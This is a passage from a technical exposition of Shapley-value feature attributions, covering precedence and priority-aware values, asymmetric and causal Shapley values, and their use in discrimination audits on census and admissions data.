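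Lee and colleagues prove that their formula is the only one of its general form in which the fraction follows the ratio of the weights and equal weights give all topological orderings equal probability. Requiring equal probability assumes that the precedence value is the right starting point. Without that requirement, the step-by-step distribution in the first column of figures would be just as admissible.

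### Penalties instead of prohibitions

A partial order either forbids an ordering or allows it. In *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, Lee and colleagues replace prohibitions with penalties. Each pair of features has a number ω_ij ≥ 0, the strength of the case for putting i before j. The violation V(π) of an ordering is the sum of ω_ij over all pairs in which j comes before i. When the individual weights λ are equal, the distribution is

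w(π) ∝ exp(−β V(π)),

where β ≥ 0 sets how much violations matter overall. At β = 0 all orderings have equal weight and the result is the Shapley value. If the rules contain no cycles, the distribution approaches that of the precedence value as β grows.

With only season and temperature, the probability that season comes first is p = 1/(1 + exp(−βω)). On the warm day, the conditional credits for season and temperature were (4p, 6 − 4p). These are (2, 4) when β = 0 and approach (4, 2) as β grows. When βω = ln 3, p is 3/4 and the credits are (3, 3). Someone who is fairly confident but not certain that season should come first can therefore use an intermediate distribution.

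The penalties also allow the rules to contain cycles. If 1 should precede 2, 2 should precede 3, and 3 should precede 1, there is no topological ordering. With equal strengths, 123, 231 and 312 each break one rule and the other three orderings break two, so for large β the distribution concentrates on the first three. Cycles cannot occur in a causal graph, but they are common when the rules come from people's preferences. Lee and colleagues valued 20 language models by their contributions to a joint answer, using a cyclic graph of human preferences between the models. The value of GPT-4 was 1.26 at β = 0 and 6.85 at β = 32. Lee and colleagues argue that the right β cannot be determined from data, because there is usually no later task to check a valuation against, and recommend reporting valuations for a range of β.

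### Irrelevant descendants

Equal weights on topological orderings are not neutral between two features that no rule connects. For example, let X₁ head a chain of k features, X₁ → X₂ → … → X_k, and let Z be unrelated to all of them. The game's value is 1 when X₁ and Z are both present and 0 otherwise, so X₂ to X_k contribute nothing.

The features of the chain have only one possible order, so Z's position determines the ordering, and there are k + 1 possible positions. X₁ gets the credit only if it comes after Z, which happens only when Z is first. Its credit is therefore 1/(k + 1), and Z gets the remaining k/(k + 1). With k = 1, each gets 1/2. With three irrelevant descendants, k = 4, and X₁'s credit falls to 1/5.

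Suppose the bike model multiplies season by advertising, and their values on one day are 4 and 3, so it predicts 12. If the dataset has only these two columns, each gets a credit of 6. If we add columns for temperature, swimming pool visits and snack sales at the pool, where season affects temperature, temperature affects visits and visits affect snack sales, the model ignores all three and they get no credit, but season's credit falls to 2.4 and advertising's rises to 9.6.

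Only the number of descendants matters, not whether they form a chain, because X₁ precedes all of them and Z can enter at k + 1 places in any arrangement of the other features. Descendants can also raise the credit of X₁. If the game has value 1 whenever X₁ or Z is present and 0 otherwise, whichever of the two comes first gets all the credit in each ordering, and with three irrelevant descendants X₁ gets 4/5 on average.

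The ordinary Shapley value does not have this property. Deleting a feature from a uniformly random ordering leaves a uniformly random ordering of the others, so a feature that never contributes anything does not affect the others' credits.

Algaba and colleagues consider the behavior of the precedence value a defect. They call a player irrelevant if neither it nor any player that has to wait for it contributes anything. They argue that removing such a player should not change anyone else's payoff, since it neither creates value nor allows others to create any. In their example, task 1 must precede task 3, task 2 must precede tasks 3 and 4, and the payoff is 1 once tasks 1, 2 and 4 are complete. The precedence value gives task 1 a share of 1/5 and task 4 a share of 4/5. Task 3 is irrelevant, but removing it changes these shares to 1/3 and 2/3.

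The change occurs because the number of places where task 3 fits depends on the order of the other tasks. Tasks 1, 2 and 4 have three possible orders: 124, 214 and 241. Task 3 can go in two places in each of 124 and 214, but only at the end of 241. Adding task 3 therefore reduces the share of orderings in which task 1 comes after tasks 2 and 4 from one in three to one in five.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the orderings represent. If a server runs the tasks one at a time and every permitted schedule is equally likely, task 1 completes the set in one schedule out of five. The need to fit in task 3 makes task 1 more likely to start early, and a share of 1/5 reflects that. In a prediction, by contrast, the model receives all the features at once, and the orderings are only a device for dividing the credit. The number of descendants of season in the dataset depends on what somebody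 decided to record, and it is hard to see why this should affect how credit is divided between season and advertising.

The entropy argument does not help much either. It leads to equal weights, which for k = 4 put Z before X₁ with probability 1/5. Someone who knew nothing about how these two features should be ordered would have no reason to think X₁ four times as likely to come first.

Deleting irrelevant features before computing the credits works only if they contribute exactly nothing. If the descendants contribute even a tiny amount, they have to stay, and the credit of X₁ is close to 1/5. An arbitrarily small change in the model that removes their contribution could then move the credit of X₁ to 1/2.

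Algaba and colleagues propose the hierarchical solution, a value that divides the dividend of each feasible coalition by counting only the orderings of that coalition's members. Task 1 then gets 1/3 whether or not task 3 exists, and in the chain game X₁ and Z each get 1/2 for every k.

Another remedy is to change the weights on the topological orderings. One can build an ordering from the front, choosing each feature with equal probability from those whose predecessors are all in place. In the chain game, either X₁ or Z must come first, so each gets a credit of 1/2 regardless of what follows X₁. Irrelevant features don't affect the credits of relevant ones in other games either. Because they never have to precede a relevant feature, the available relevant features are always equally likely to be the next relevant one chosen. Building from the end, as in the uncorrected version of the priority-aware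 procedure, makes the problem worse, because X₁ follows Z only if all k features of the chain are chosen before Z, each with probability 1/2.

| Weights on the topological orderings | X₁'s credit, k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (precedence value) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Built from the end | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Built from the front | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Building from the front is also biased. The last feature in a chain of four follows Z with probability 15/16, compared with 4/5 under equal weights. This does not violate the principle of Algaba and colleagues, because the feature's predecessors are relevant whenever the feature is, but the distribution still treats two unrelated features unequally.

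### Counting and grouping the orderings

The precedence value averages over L orderings, and even finding L is hard in general. Brightwell and Winkler proved in 1991 that counting topological orderings is #P-complete, so a fast method for it would also give a fast method for counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Computing the precedence value is at least as hard, even when v takes only the values 0 and 1. In the game where v is 1 when all features are present and 0 otherwise, a feature's credit is the share of topological orderings in which it comes last. If we remove a feature with positive credit and repeat the calculation on the remaining features until none are left, the product of the removed features' credits is 1/L. A fast method for the precedence value would therefore also give L.

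For some graphs, however, the rules make the computation easier. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) studies the precedence value with the conditional value function. One of its results concerns Naive Bayes distributions, in which a single root feature influences all the others, and the others are independent given the root. For such distributions, computing ordinary Shapley values is #P-hard even if the model uses only one feature. Learning the value of one child changes the probabilities for the root and, through it, for all the other children, so the effects of the features cannot be separated.

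If the root has to come first, this difficulty disappears. The root's credit is v({root}) − v(∅) in every ordering. Once its value is fixed, the remaining features are independent, so their credits are ordinary Shapley values for independent features. Companeetz and colleagues prove that, for any family of models, the precedence value is computable in polynomial time under Naive Bayes distributions exactly when ordinary Shapley values are computable in polynomial time for independent features. Decision trees meet this condition. The theorem requires the orderings to follow the arrows of the probability model, and the authors warn that these arrows do not always represent causes.

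For other graphs, they save work by grouping orderings, as the textbook formula for Shapley values does. All orderings with the same set of predecessors for feature i form one class, and the formula for its credit becomes

φ_i = Σ_B (c(B)/L) [v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B)],

where c(B) is the number of topological orderings in which exactly the features in B come before i.

When the graph is a tree with arrows leading away from the root, every class contains all of i's ancestors and none of its descendants. Only the unrelated features vary. Suppose the root r has children i and y, and y has children a and b. There are eight topological orderings, but only five possible sets of predecessors for i:

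{r}, {r, y}, {r, y, a}, {r, y, b}, {r, y, a, b}.

They account for 2, 2, 1, 1 and 2 orderings. For trees, Companeetz and colleagues give an algorithm that finds all the classes and their sizes without listing the orderings, in time polynomial in the number of features and classes. The result does not depend on the model, so a user can reuse it when the model changes.

They tested the method on Child, a standard example network, after removing some arrows so that no two features had more than one path between them. The graph had about 7.41 × 10¹¹ topological orderings but about 2,003 classes per feature on average, and computing all the classes took less than a second. Each class requires two evaluations of v, so a typical feature needs about 4,000 evaluations instead of more than a trillion.

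Grouping does not always help this much. A shallow tree can have very many classes, although the paper concludes that shallow trees have few. Its upper bound for a tree of depth h with l leaves is hˡ + 1, which has the number of leaves in the exponent. In a Naive Bayes graph with n features, for example, any subset of the other n − 2 children can precede a given child, which makes 2ⁿ⁻² classes. The theorem for Naive Bayes distributions avoids this problem with a different method.

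### Sampling the orderings

When there are too many classes, one can average over a random sample of topological orderings. To sample them with equal probability, Companeetz and colleagues choose the first feature with probability proportional to the number of orderings that begin with it, then repeat for the remaining features. In the bike example, two orderings begin with season and one with advertising, so season comes first with probability 2/3. A simple program might instead choose season or advertising with equal probability, which would produce the distribution built from the front.

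This method needs the counts that are hard to compute in general. For graphs with at most one path between any two features, Companeetz and colleagues developed a counting algorithm that is fast as long as no feature has many neighbors. On the Child network, drawing 1,000 orderings took 1.1 seconds, and the resulting credits had an average relative error of about 8%. The relative errors were largest for features with very small true credits. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orderings, so halving it would take about 4,000 orderings.

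Adjacent-swap sampling works for any partial order and needs no counts. It starts from any topological ordering and repeatedly picks two neighboring places at random. If the features in them are incomparable, they trade places, and otherwise the ordering stays as it is. In the bike example, this moves back and forth along the line

123 — 132 — 312.

At each end of the line, one of the two possible swaps would put temperature before season, so the process stays at that ordering half the time. Every move is as likely as its reverse, so in the long run the process spends equal time on each ordering.

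For the priority-aware value, Lee and colleagues accept a swap from π to π′ with probability w(π′)/w(π), or 1 if that ratio is larger than 1. Most of the factors in the ratio cancel. If the swap involves places t and t + 1, the ratio is the average weight λ of the candidates in M_t before the swap, divided by the average after it. When advertising has weight 2, moving from 123 to 132 changes the candidates for the second place from temperature alone to season and advertising. The average weight rises from 1 to 3/2, so the process accepts the swap with probability 2/3. This agrees with the table, where the two orderings have weights 1/2 and 1/3.

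Successive orderings differ by at most one swap, so a program has to discard the early ones and keep only some of the rest. Lee and colleagues tested four families of artificial graphs and found that the number of swaps needed before the sample converged grew roughly with n², much more slowly than the theoretical worst case. Very unequal weights made little difference. However, their criterion for convergence was fairly loose. It required the probability that one feature precedes another to be within 1/4 of its correct value for every pair. On the warm day, where season's credit is 4p, an error of 1/4 in p would shift 1 of the 6 units of credit between season and temperature.

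## Causes first or effects first: asymmetric Shapley values

Weighted orderings entered model explanation as a way to reflect causal direction, which is one of several possible reasons for putting one feature before another. Frye and colleagues called the resulting attributions asymmetric Shapley values. Game theorists already knew them as random-order values or quasivalues, as a referee noted in the reviews posted by NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper in 2020. Frye and colleagues added an argument against weighting all orderings equally and two causal rules for choosing unequal weights.

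### The argument against symmetry

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Symmetry gives equal credit to two features that carry the same information about the prediction.
2. A cause and an effect that determine each other exactly carry the same information.
3. In such a pair, the cause should get all the credit.
4. Therefore, an explanation method should not have to satisfy symmetry.

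The statement about symmetry holds for the conditional value function, which Frye and colleagues use for their asymmetric values. It fails for the marginal function, as in the earlier example where temperature always equals half the season's value and the model reads only temperature. The argument therefore matters only to someone who already prefers the conditional function.

Features that determine each other exactly are rare in real data. On the warm day in the bike example, season and temperature are not interchangeable, so the symmetry axiom does not directly constrain their credits. But the four axioms together fix the credits for every value function, including the (2, 4) of that day, so giving up symmetry for perfectly matched pairs also allows other credits for loosely matched ones.

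Most of the disagreement is about whether the cause should get all the credit. Frye and colleagues write cautiously that one "might want" to credit the cause alone. In the example with exactly matched features, a model that uses only temperature, 2x₂, and a model that uses only season, x₁, agree on every day that can occur. On a day with season 4 and temperature 2, both predict 4. The conditional value function is the same for both models, so putting season first gives season a credit of 4 and temperature a credit of 0 in each. This describes the temperature-only model poorly, because its predictions would follow temperature if a strange year broke the link between season and temperature.

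A NeurIPS referee similarly asked whether the method gives a wrong explanation when one feature causes another but the model has learned to treat them equally. It does if the explanation is meant to describe the model's calculations, but (4, 0) is defensible as an account of why this day has a high prediction, given how weather works.

The credit also depends on how far back the recorded causes go. The Earth's position in its orbit determines the season, so adding a column for it would take all 4 units of credit from season. Equal weights have a related weakness, because every duplicate column dilutes the credit of the others, but the original column still keeps a share.

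Research on human judgment doesn't settle the matter either. Heskes and colleagues cite one theory that people judge causes by sampling possible scenarios, which resembles averaging over orderings, and another that people who look back on a chain of events give most of the credit or blame to the root cause. They conclude that the better explanation may depend on the context.

Frye and colleagues put an effect before its cause in one of their own experiments, so they can't hold that causes always deserve the credit. Their conclusion needs only the weaker premise that users sometimes have a good reason to treat equally informative features unequally. That premise makes symmetry optional, but it doesn't show that unequal weights make an explanation causal. Another NeurIPS referee called the argument "a bit circular" and, after reading the authors' reply, still saw no theoretical account of how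 the weights bring in causality. Heskes and colleagues would keep symmetry and put the causal knowledge into the value function instead.

### Distal and proximate weightings

The **distal** weighting favors remote causes. It is Faigle and Kern's precedence value with rules taken from a causal graph. It gives equal weight to every ordering that places all known ancestors before their descendants, and no weight to the others. The **proximate** weighting favors immediate causes by reversing the rules, so that all known descendants come before their ancestors.

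In the bike example, each weighting allows only one ordering. The table lists the credits for the warm day and for two other days, both with a temperature of 1. Season's credit comes first in each pair.

| Season | Temperature | Prediction | Causes first | Effects first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 6 | (4, 2) | (0, 6) |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | (4, −2) | (0, 2) |
| −2 | 1 | 2 | (−2, 4) | (0, 2) |

When causes come first, season's credit includes the effect of the usual temperature for that season, and temperature's credit measures the effect of any departure from it. A temperature of 1 is cool when season is 4, so its credit is −2, and warm when season is −2, so its credit is 4.

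When effects come first, temperature's Shapley value is the full change in the expected prediction from learning the temperature, and season's is any further change from then learning the season. This model does not use season, so season's value is zero, and the two days with the same temperature get the same explanation.

*Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues, 2023) gives a use for both causes-first and effects-first orderings. In a mobile phone network, the configuration of a base station affects its load and interference, which affect the quality of the radio channel and, in turn, the user's experience. An engineer looking for the root cause of a fault would put causes first. Someone checking a model for discrimination might put effects first, to see what a sensitive attribute adds beyond the factors through which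 it may legitimately affect the prediction.

The names "distal" and "proximate" fit only when the features cause the outcome. In medical diagnosis, the disease often causes the features. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) compare two chains. If X influences M and M influences the outcome, putting causes first gives X credit for all its information about the outcome. If the outcome influences M and M influences X, the same rule puts M before X, and X gets no credit because M already carries all of X's information about the outcome. The rule thus credits the feature farthest from the outcome in the first chain and the nearest one in the second.

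Neither weighting requires a complete causal graph. A user who knows only that one feature is a cause of the rest can put it first and weight all orderings of the others equally. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) works through an example with four features where the only rule is that genes come before disease state, which leaves 12 of the 24 orderings.

However, the weighting treats a missing rule the same as a known absence of influence. If nobody knows whether temperature affects advertising, both orders get positive weight, just as they would if an experiment had ruled the effect out. Dividing the features into an earlier and a later group makes part of the result independent of such gaps, because the credits of the earlier group add up to the gain from knowing that whole group, regardless of the order within it.

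### Sex and income in census data

Frye and colleagues tested the distal weighting on the Census Income data, a public dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Their neural network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, classified 84.7% of the test set correctly. Always guessing the larger class would be right 76% of the time.

They put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, which include marital status, education and working class. They weighted all orderings within each group equally. This leaves 4! × 8! = 967,680 orderings, or one in 495 of the total.

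Under the conditional value function, a feature's positive and negative credits cancel over the whole dataset, as Kelen and colleagues show for regression, so simply averaging the credits over many people does not summarize them. Frye and colleagues instead explain the probability that the network assigns to each person's actual class, then average those credits. A feature's average is its mean contribution to the probability of the actual class.

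They call the total of these averages the model's accuracy above a baseline. Accuracy here is how often the answers would be right if each were drawn at random with the network's probabilities, not the 84.7%. One of the NeurIPS referees found the word confusing for this reason. If the network's average output matches the class balance, the baseline is 0.76² + 0.24², or about 63.5%.

Frye and colleagues computed marginal, conditional and asymmetric Shapley values. The marginal values showed that the network relied directly on marital status, and more so than on relationship, a feature with values such as "husband". The two features are so closely correlated that their conditional values were equal. Sex had a fairly small conditional value, but it had the largest value when the four demographic features came first in the ordering, at roughly 3% of accuracy. Their explanation is that sex predicts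 marital status, relationship, occupation and weekly hours well enough to be a strong predictor of income on its own.

This result reflects the data more than the network's use of sex. When sex comes first, its contribution depends on the expected prediction for men and for women. In a network that fits the data well, these expected predictions are close to the shares of men and women with high incomes, whichever inputs the network uses. Removing sex from the inputs would barely change them if the remaining features carried nearly all of its information about income. The large value is useful for learning whether predicted incomes differ by sex, but it doesn't mean that the network uses sex.

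### When going first lowers a cause's credit

In the census experiment, each demographic feature got at least as much credit when placed first as when all orderings were weighted equally. This doesn't always happen, although Frye and colleagues present it as a consequence of the ordering. It happens when the features mostly repeat each other's information. When they are more informative together than separately, the later features get the extra credit.

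Kelen and colleagues found such a case in data on violent crime in 2,215 US communities. They measured credit as the percentage of the variance in crime rates that a feature removes. The share of residents aged 12 to 29 removed 7.58% on its own, and the share of men who had never married removed 9.22%. Together they removed 22.70%, more than the sum of the two, even though their correlation of 0.79 would suggest a good deal of overlap.

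A young population has more men who have not married yet, so the distal weighting would put age first. The credits calculated from these figures are below, with age first in each pair. The second row is for an additive model, which sums a separate function of each feature and so has no interactions between features. The additive model's two features together removed 10.83% of the variance.

| Type of model | Age first | Equal weights |
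|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | (7.6, 15.1) | (10.5, 12.2) |
| Additive | (7.6, 3.3) | (4.6, 6.2) |

Putting the cause first lowers its credit from 10.5 to 7.6 in the unrestricted model and raises it from 4.6 to 7.6 in the additive one. Kelen and colleagues therefore recommend asymmetric values with additive models. They prove that the later feature then gets no bonus as long as the two parts of the model's output are not negatively correlated.

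Following the recommendation means explaining a different model from the one that may already be in use, and the replacement can be less accurate. With all 124 features of the crime data, the additive model left 40.6% of the variance unexplained, compared with 38.0% for an unrestricted model. In data on air pollution in five Chinese cities, the additive model left 83.3% unexplained and the unrestricted one 62.5%.

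### College admissions and resolving variables

Frye and colleagues also proposed a test for discrimination that uses a concept from causal research on fairness. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) defines a resolving variable as one that a protected attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if a chain of arrows leads to it from the protected attribute without passing through a resolving variable.

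In their example, women had a lower overall admission rate than men at Berkeley. Women applied to more competitive departments, and after adjusting for department, their rate was slightly higher than men's. Anyone who accepts the choice of department as a legitimate reason for the gap treats that choice as a resolving variable.

To measure what gender adds beyond department, Frye and colleagues give weight only to orderings in which department comes before gender. Gender influences the choice of department, so this puts an effect before its cause, the reverse of the census experiment. A NeurIPS referee found the switch inconsistent and, after the authors' reply, was still concerned that readers would not know when to use each direction. But the two experiments have different aims. The census values measure what sex reveals by any route, whereas the admissions values are meant to leave out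 the route through department.

Frye and colleagues generated two artificial datasets with three recorded features: gender, department and test score. Half the applicants are women. Department 1 receives applications from 80% of the women and 20% of the men, and the rest apply to department 0. Test scores follow the same normal distribution for everyone. In the "fair" dataset, admission depends only on score and department. In the "unfair" one, it also depends on unrecorded referrals, which two thirds of men and one third of women have.

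According to the text, 62% of men and 38% of women get in under the fair process, because women prefer the more competitive department. The equation in the appendix gives the opposite. It sets the probability of admission to

sigmoid(score + 2 × department − 1),

where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Averaged over scores, this admits about 70% of applicants to department 1 and 30% of applicants to department 0, so the department that women prefer is the easier one. The admission rate for women is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%, and for men it is 38%.

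Reversing the sign of the department term and adjusting the constant so that half of all applicants still get in makes the fair data match the rates in the text and brings the unfair data close to them.

| Dataset | Women and men admitted, printed equation | Department sign reversed | Rates in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 62%, 38% | 38%, 62% | 38%, 62% |
| Unfair | 55%, 45% | 34%, 66% | 36%, 64% |

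This is most likely a misprint. It does not affect the logic of the test, because in the fair data gender acts only through department, whichever department is harder to enter.

Frye and colleagues trained a small neural network on each dataset, reaching test accuracies of 73.6% and 73.2%. They averaged the credits as they had for the census. Gender's value was close to zero for the fair data and clearly above zero for the unfair data, where the network could use gender as a stand-in for the missing referrals.

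They argue that symmetric Shapley values could not have made this distinction, because both networks vary with all three features. A NeurIPS referee asked to see how existing methods would perform, but the published figure shows only the asymmetric values. Ordinary marginal values would also separate the two cases if the networks fit the data perfectly. The fair network would not use gender, so gender would get zero credit for every applicant, while the unfair network would use it.

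### What a zero for gender means

The zero in the fair case is weaker evidence than it looks, because of the way Frye and colleagues average the credits. Let Y be 1 for applicants whom the university admitted and 0 for the others. Let S be the features known before gender, and m the model's expected prediction once gender is known too. Gender's average contribution when it joins S is then

2 × E[ Cov(Y, m | S) ],

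or twice the average covariance between actual admissions and the model's expected predictions among applicants who share the same S. If actual admissions do not depend on gender within these groups, the covariance is zero, whatever the model does.

Suppose a model that admits every man and no woman is applied to the fair data. Before gender is known, its expected prediction for an applicant to department 0 is 80%, the share of men there. Learning the applicant's gender changes this to 100% or 0%. Men and women in that department have the same actual admission rate, so these changes do not make the right answer more probable on average. Gender's value is therefore exactly zero, although the model decides by gender alone. This also explains how the value could vanish for the trained network even though, as Frye and colleagues note, its output varied with gender.

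Small positive values are also easy to misread. In the unfair data, men are about 11.5 percentage points more likely than women to be admitted, whichever department they apply to. Even for a model that fits the data perfectly, gender's value would be only about 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, because the covariance depends on the square of the gap.

A measure better suited to an audit compares the two groups directly by subtracting a feature's average credit among women from its average credit among men, using the predicted probability of admission for everyone. The differences for all features add up to the gap between the groups' average predictions. Pan, Cui and colleagues (2021) describe this measure in *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition* and trace it to earlier work by Lundberg and others. The numbers below, in percentage points, show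 how it divides the gap when department comes before gender, using the equations with the department sign reversed.

| Data and model | Gender's value in accuracy | Gap between men and women | Gap credited to gender | Gap credited to department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair data, perfect fit | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Unfair data, perfect fit | 0.4 | 32 | 7 | 25 |
| Fair data, model admits all men and no women | 0 | 100 | 64 | 36 |

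The group comparison detects the extreme model, but it attributes 36 of the 100 points to department, which that model ignores. Because department comes first in the ordering, the conditional value function credits it with everything it reveals about an applicant, including gender. For the same reason, gender gets only 7 points in the unfair data instead of 11.5. The more closely a resolving variable is correlated with the protected attribute, the more direct discrimination this weighting can hide. Setting the department by intervention, rather than observing it, would avoid the problem because a department set this way reveals nothing about gender.

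Pan and colleagues object that credits for features do not account for how the features are connected, so they go further and divide the gap among the causal paths from the protected attribute to the prediction.

The weighting can also understate discrimination through features that are not resolving variables. Suppose a biased test lowers women's scores, and the model uses only score and department. Nobody has declared the score a resolving variable, so its effect should count in full. Three orderings put department before gender:

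department, gender, score

department, score, gender

score, department, gender

Gender gets credit for the biased test only in the first of these orderings. In the other two, the test score is already known, so gender adds nothing and its Shapley value is a third of what it should be. An auditor can correct this by putting the resolving variables first, then the protected attribute, then everything else.

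Even if a protected feature got zero credit for every individual, the model could still treat groups differently, because the credits measure only changes in the expected prediction. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an example in which the model's output depends only on a feature X₁, and the protected feature is the square of X₁. If X₁ is symmetric around zero, learning its square does not change the expected prediction, so the protected feature gets no credit in any ordering. Yet people with a large square get extreme predictions and people with a small square get moderate ones, so an admission cutoff could accept very different shares of the two groups.

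Gender can also have a value above zero when the university does not discriminate. Suppose all women apply to the competitive department but only ambitious men do, and the department admits ambitious applicants more often without considering gender. Men who apply there will have a higher admission rate, and if the data do not record ambition, a model will learn to use gender as a clue to it. Gender's positive value would then accurately reflect how the model makes predictions but would be misleading about how the department admits applicants. Martin and Haufe call this collider bias, a misleading association between two variables that appears when one holds fixed something they both affect, here the choice of department.

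All these results also depend on the decision to call department a resolving variable. If the university gave fewer places to departments because women preferred them, gender would still get zero. One of the NeurIPS referees objected to this "hidden" definition of fairness, which in effect counts a model as fair if gender has no relation to the outcome beyond what the other recorded features explain. Kilbertus and colleagues make the decision explicit, but it is still a moral or legal judgment that can't be derived from the data.

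Even if people agree on the resolving variables, asymmetric Shapley values cannot always show whether a predictor has unresolved discrimination. Kilbertus and colleagues had already proved a theorem about observational criteria, which use only the joint distribution of the features, the outcome and the prediction. No such criterion can determine in general whether the best possible predictor has unresolved discrimination, because two causal graphs can produce the same data and differ on that point. For this predictor, asymmetric values with the conditional value function depend only on the joint distribution and the list of resolving variables, so the theorem applies to them. Frye and colleagues therefore go too far in calling their method an "unambiguous test for unfair discrimination".

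The proof relies on graphs in which some variables are independent despite being causally connected, for instance because two effects cancel. Researchers often assume that this does not happen, and under that assumption observational data can sometimes settle the question. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that the assumption is risky for predictors, since a designer who wants a prediction to be independent of gender may create such a cancellation on purpose.

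## Causal Shapley values: interventions in the value function

Heskes and colleagues compute causal Shapley values by keeping Shapley's equal weights and adding causal knowledge through an interventional value function, v. All four of Shapley's axioms therefore still hold, including symmetry. Two features now count as interchangeable when setting either one always has the same effect on the expected prediction.

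Heskes et al. consider interventions in the value function a more direct and robust way to use causal knowledge than asymmetric weights, because asymmetric credits can jump when a causal link of zero strength is added to the graph. The method can also divide each credit into the feature's direct effect on the prediction and its indirect effect through other features.

### Direct and indirect effects

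Suppose feature i joins the features in B, and let R be the features that come later. The division uses three expected predictions:

before = E[ f(x_B, X_i, X_R) | do(X_B = x_B) ],

halfway = E[ f(x_B, x_i, X_R) | do(X_B = x_B) ],

after = E[ f(x_B, x_i, X_R) | do(X_B = x_B, X_i = x_i) ].

We get the halfway number by entering the value of feature i into the model while leaving the later features distributed as they were before. The **direct effect** is the halfway number minus the before number. The **indirect effect** is the after number minus the halfway number, which is the further change from updating the distribution of the later features. The two effects sum to the whole contribution.

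On the warm day, season is 4, temperature is 3 and the model is 2x₂, where x₂ is temperature. Season has no direct effect because the model doesn't use it, so its contribution of 4 when it comes first is entirely indirect. Temperature has only a direct effect, which is 2 if it comes after season and 6 if it comes before.

Suppose a model uses both features, with f = x₁ + 2x₂, so that its prediction for the warm day is 10. Suppose also that the expected season on a day with temperature 3 is 3. With equal weights on both orderings, the credits are as follows.

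| Value function | Season, direct | Season, indirect | Temperature, direct | Temperature, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Conditional | 2.5 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Interventional | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The marginal value function has no indirect effects because setting one feature does not change the distribution of the others. The conditional value function gives temperature an indirect credit of 1.5, even though temperature does not cause the season. Under the interventional value function, setting the temperature does not change the distribution of the season, so this credit disappears.

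The division is harder to interpret when features interact inside the model. Suppose the model multiplies season by temperature and the average prediction is 2. Setting season to 4 while temperature keeps its average of 0 lowers the expected prediction to 0, so season's direct effect is −2 when it comes first. The average prediction was above zero only because season and temperature were correlated, and fixing the season breaks that correlation.

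### Four causal structures with the same data

Heskes and colleagues compare the methods on four causal structures. In all four, the two features have the same joint distribution, and the model's output depends only on feature 2.

- **Chain:** feature 1 causes feature 2, as season causes temperature in the bike example.
- **Fork:** feature 2 causes feature 1. A model of hotel occupancy might read the season and ignore the temperature.
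- **Confounder:** a hidden variable causes both. Obesity and sleep apnea might share a genetic predisposition, in a model that predicts sleep from apnea alone.
- **Cycle:** each feature influences the other, which is the more common view of obesity and apnea.

All four causal structures use the numbers from the warm day, with x₁ = 4, x₂ = 3, an expected X₂ of 0.5x₁ and a prediction of 2x₂ = 6. Since the model reads only feature 2, v({2}) is always 6, and only v({1}) can vary. Observing feature 1 makes the expected prediction 4 in every structure. Setting feature 1 also makes it 4 in the chain and the cycle, where feature 1 influences feature 2, but has no effect in the fork and the confounder. The table lists feature 1's credit first.

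| Method | Chain | Fork | Confounder | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) |
| Conditional, equal weights | (2, 4) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Conditional, causes first | (4, 2) | (0, 6) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Causal, equal weights | (2, 4) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | (2, 4) |
| Causal, causes first | (4, 2) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | (2, 4) |

The marginal row is the same for both weightings. Conditional values with equal weights are also the same for all four structures. Putting causes first corrects the values for the fork, because it removes the ordering in which temperature gets credit for revealing the season.

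It cannot correct for the confounder. Obesity and apnea do not cause each other in that structure, so no rule removes either ordering, and obesity keeps a credit of 2. This credit accurately reflects the information obesity provides, since an obese patient is more likely to have the gene and therefore apnea. But it is wrong as a causal explanation, because losing weight would not change this patient's apnea or the prediction, so the causal values give obesity zero credit.

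The result for the cycle assumes that setting a feature has the same consequences as observing it, which is true if the other feature keeps readjusting to its usual distribution given the current value of the first. Ordinary feedback equations behave differently. Suppose each feature equals a times the other plus independent noise of equal variance. The expected value of feature 2 then rises by 2a/(1 + a²) per unit when we observe feature 1, but only by a when we set it. An observed slope of 0.5 requires a ≈ 0.27, and the causal credits become about (1.1, 4.9) instead of (2, 4).

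### When observing and setting give the same credits

Some combinations of v and w give the same credits. For example, asymmetric conditional and asymmetric causal values are equal when the features have no hidden common causes. In the table, the two causes-first rows differ only for the confounder.

To see why, take a causal graph without hidden common causes. The probability of any case is the product, over all features, of each feature's probability given its parents. Now let S be a feasible coalition, which contains every ancestor of its members. All the parents of features in S are then in S themselves, so P(x_S) is the product of the factors for S alone. Dividing it out leaves

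P(X_R | X_S = x_S) = Π_{j in R} P(X_j | parents of j) = P(X_R | do(X_S = x_S)).

Observing a coalition's features differs from intervening on them only because observation gives information about their causes outside the coalition. The features in a feasible coalition have no causes outside it, so the two value functions give the same value for that coalition. Asymmetric methods use topological orderings, which contain only feasible coalitions, so the two functions agree on every coalition these methods evaluate.

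*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* describes the two methods as equivalent whenever the graph is known, which is correct only if the graph includes all common causes. Suppose season causes temperature but a hidden variable also affects both, so that setting the season shifts temperature by 0.2 per unit, while observing it shifts expected temperature by 0.5 per unit. Season still has to come first in the ordering, but its conditional credit is 4 and its causal credit is 1.6.

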